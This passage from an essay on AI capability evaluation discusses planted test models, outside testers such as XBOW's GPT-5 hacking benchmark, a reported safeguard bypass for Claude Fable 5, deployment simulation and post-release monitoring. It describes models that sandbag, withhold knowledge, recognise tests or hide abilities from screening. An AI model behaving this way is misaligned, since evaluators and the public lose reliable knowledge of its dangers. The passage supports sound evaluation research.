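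Researchers can also make suitable models by training. They call a model deliberately given some trait a *model organism*, after the laboratory animals biologists study. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sets out three requirements. The model must reliably show the intended behavior, it must keep its general abilities, and its writing and internal activity must not contain obvious, unrealistic signs of the training. The paper is about tools for studying a model's internal workings, but the same requirements make sense for a planted positive. If a screening test recognised the model by its odd writing, the test would seem more sensitive than it is.

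Four of the earlier projects in the paper's comparison measured how often the model showed the target behavior. Only one of the four fully reported whether the model had kept its knowledge, and none reported whether its written reasoning still looked natural.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows how hard it can be to make a good test case. Its models withhold knowledge of software vulnerabilities. The main one stayed close to the original model in general ability, but none fully kept the ability to describe hard vulnerabilities accurately, partly because the original model couldn't find them reliably either and partly because the grading model applied a strict standard. If a planted model doesn't have the dangerous ability, a low score is correct, and counting it as a miss would make the screening test look worse than it is.

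A convincing check would also need many different models. To show with 95 percent confidence that a test flags at least 90 percent of dangerous models, a developer would need 29 planted models, and the test would have to flag every one. They could not all be versions of the same model, because a test that flags one version will probably flag the others. The set should include models that refuse, models that need good tools, models with one narrow skill and models that sandbag.

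Making 29 dangerous models is risky because someone could steal them. Developers could instead train a model to be unusually good at a harmless skill, such as troubleshooting safe chemistry experiments, and check whether its scores on general benchmarks rise. This would show whether the first layer can detect a narrow gain, although the result might not carry over to a dangerous skill.

No developer or institute appears to have published a test of its routine screening against planted models with a dangerous capability. The closest published exercise is the UK auditing game by Taylor and colleagues. It had the right design, including harmless decoys to measure false alarms, but it tested skilled investigators with weeks of working time, not an automated screening test. OpenAI's maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to being a suitable planted model, but the company judged it to be below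 its High capability threshold, so a screening test would have been right to pass it.

### Bringing in other testers

Outside testers may have better tools than the developer, so they are most useful when the developer's own tests understate what a model can do. GPT-5 is the clearest example. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* treated the model as High in biology and chemistry but not in cybersecurity. GPT-5 did about as well as its predecessor o3 on hacking challenges, and it could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided.

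About a week after the release, XBOW, a company whose AI agents look for security flaws in clients' systems, published very different findings in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025). When the company switched its agent from a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models to GPT-5, the agent's success rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55 to 79 percent. XBOW also repeated a run on real targets that it had done at a security conference the week before. With GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

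The GPT-5 agent was also more consistent. A single run of it found 70 percent of the flaws that the old agent had found, while a single run of the old agent found 23 percent of the flaws that the GPT-5 agent had found. The median number of steps needed to build a working attack fell from 24 to 17.

De Moor and Ziegler attribute much of the difference to XBOW's harness. It gives the model hacking tools built for language models, divides work among specialised agents, and uses a central coordinator to decide what to examine next. GPT-5 could also write long, correct sequences of commands that combined exploration with attack. The older o3 had not helped XBOW much, so although OpenAI found the two models comparable, they apparently performed quite differently in this harness.

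XBOW sells the harness, and these are its own figures. It also compared GPT-5 with a mixture of other companies' models, whereas OpenAI compared it with o3. De Moor and Ziegler don't dispute OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5, and nothing they report shows that the model was High. OpenAI had described its results as probable lower bounds. Still, a gain that barely showed in OpenAI's tests was large when a specialist tested the model, and the public learned this only after the release.

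Before the release, OpenAI had an outside tester, Irregular, evaluate GPT-5's cyber abilities. Irregular concluded that the model was smarter than earlier ones but "still falls short of being a dependable offensive security tool". That may well have been true in Irregular's own tests. The difference suggests that a developer gains more from a second tester with a very different harness than from one whose methods resemble its own and may share its blind spots.

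The delay was only a week, but anyone with access to GPT-5 could have started building a similar harness on the day of release. A developer could eliminate the delay by giving specialist firms access before release. That requires time and money, and Axios reports that soaring computing costs and the pace of development are putting pressure on testers.

Outside reports don't always reveal a missed capability. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, government officials told the company about a possible narrow way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws (quoted in Willison, 2026). After reviewing a report of the method, the company said that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, the officials had found a weakness in the safeguards, not a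 new ability. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and an independent comparison of the models would have been more convincing.

### Watching the model in use

Real use exposes a model to longer and more varied tasks than tests do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that the company gave to a limited number of employees. They saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to build new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, gave users more control, and then restored limited access. Similarly, the most serious problems with Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared only during internal use.

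In both cases, the developer learned of the problem before public release but after employees had started relying on the model. Both cases concern what a model did, and only indirectly what it was able to do. Monitoring is good at finding unwanted actions because each one leaves a record, but it can't reveal a dangerous ability that no one has used yet.

OpenAI uses monitoring to check its predictions. In a method called Deployment Simulation, it takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's answers and has the new model answer instead. OpenAI looks for new kinds of failure in the answers and estimates how common each kind will be. After release, it measures how common they are in real conversations and compares the results with its predictions.

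OpenAI tested deployment simulation on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method generally outperformed traditional evaluations. It may also help with models that recognise tests, because the requests come from real users.

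Wrong predictions eventually show up with this method, which provides a kind of evidence that screening tests for dangerous capabilities lack. But the method would be hard to apply directly to those capabilities, because few ordinary users ask for help with a cyberattack, and those who do may hide their purpose. Even if a failure never appeared in 1.3 million conversations, its rate could still be as high as about 1 in 430,000, by the rule of three. At 500 million conversations a week, that could mean more than 1,000 failures a week.

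Developers could copy the principle, though. Before each in-depth test, they could write down the result they expect based on the screening scores, and later count how often they were wrong. AISI's mistaken forecast about its hardest cyber range shows how informative such a record can be.

Google says it tries to learn from incidents and from monitoring after release, and uses what it learns to improve its tools and training. This safeguard is much weaker for open-weight models because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't see how they are used.

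There seems to be no public case in which routine monitoring after release revealed a severe capability that in-depth tests had missed. The break-in at Hugging Face did reveal an ability that OpenAI had underestimated, but it happened during a test of an unreleased model.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it can still miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety buffer | Growth between full assessments | Sudden jumps, wrong proxies, sandbagging | Measured trends, but Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of one |
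| METR's one-hour limit | Growth during the next scale-up | Models with uneven abilities | Expert judgment; **no experimental check** |
| Scheduled in-depth tests | Triggers that don't fire | Dangers that appear between tests | **No published case of a catch** |
| Random audits | Any miss that the in-depth test can detect | Most individual misses, if audits are few | **None published** |
| Targeted audits | Borderline or suspicious models | Models that hide their ability well | **None published**; the GPT-4o update is a partial parallel |
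| Planted positives | Unknown sensitivity of a screening test | Kinds of danger that nobody planted | **None for routine screening**; one small sandbagging exercise |
| Outside testers | Weak elicitation by the developer | Whatever their methods also overlook | XBOW's own figures for GPT-5 |
| Monitoring in use | Rare failures and failures in long tasks | Abilities nobody has used; private use of open weights | Good for behavior; **none for severe capabilities** |
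| Several different triggers | Blind spots of a single trigger | Blind spots that the triggers share | Medical studies; **none for dangerous AI models** |
| Stronger elicitation | Scores that are too low | Methods invented later | Experiments with token budgets, harnesses and fine-tuning |
| Precautionary safeguards | Saturated or inconclusive tests | Models that nobody suspects | Suspicion proved correct for Astra |
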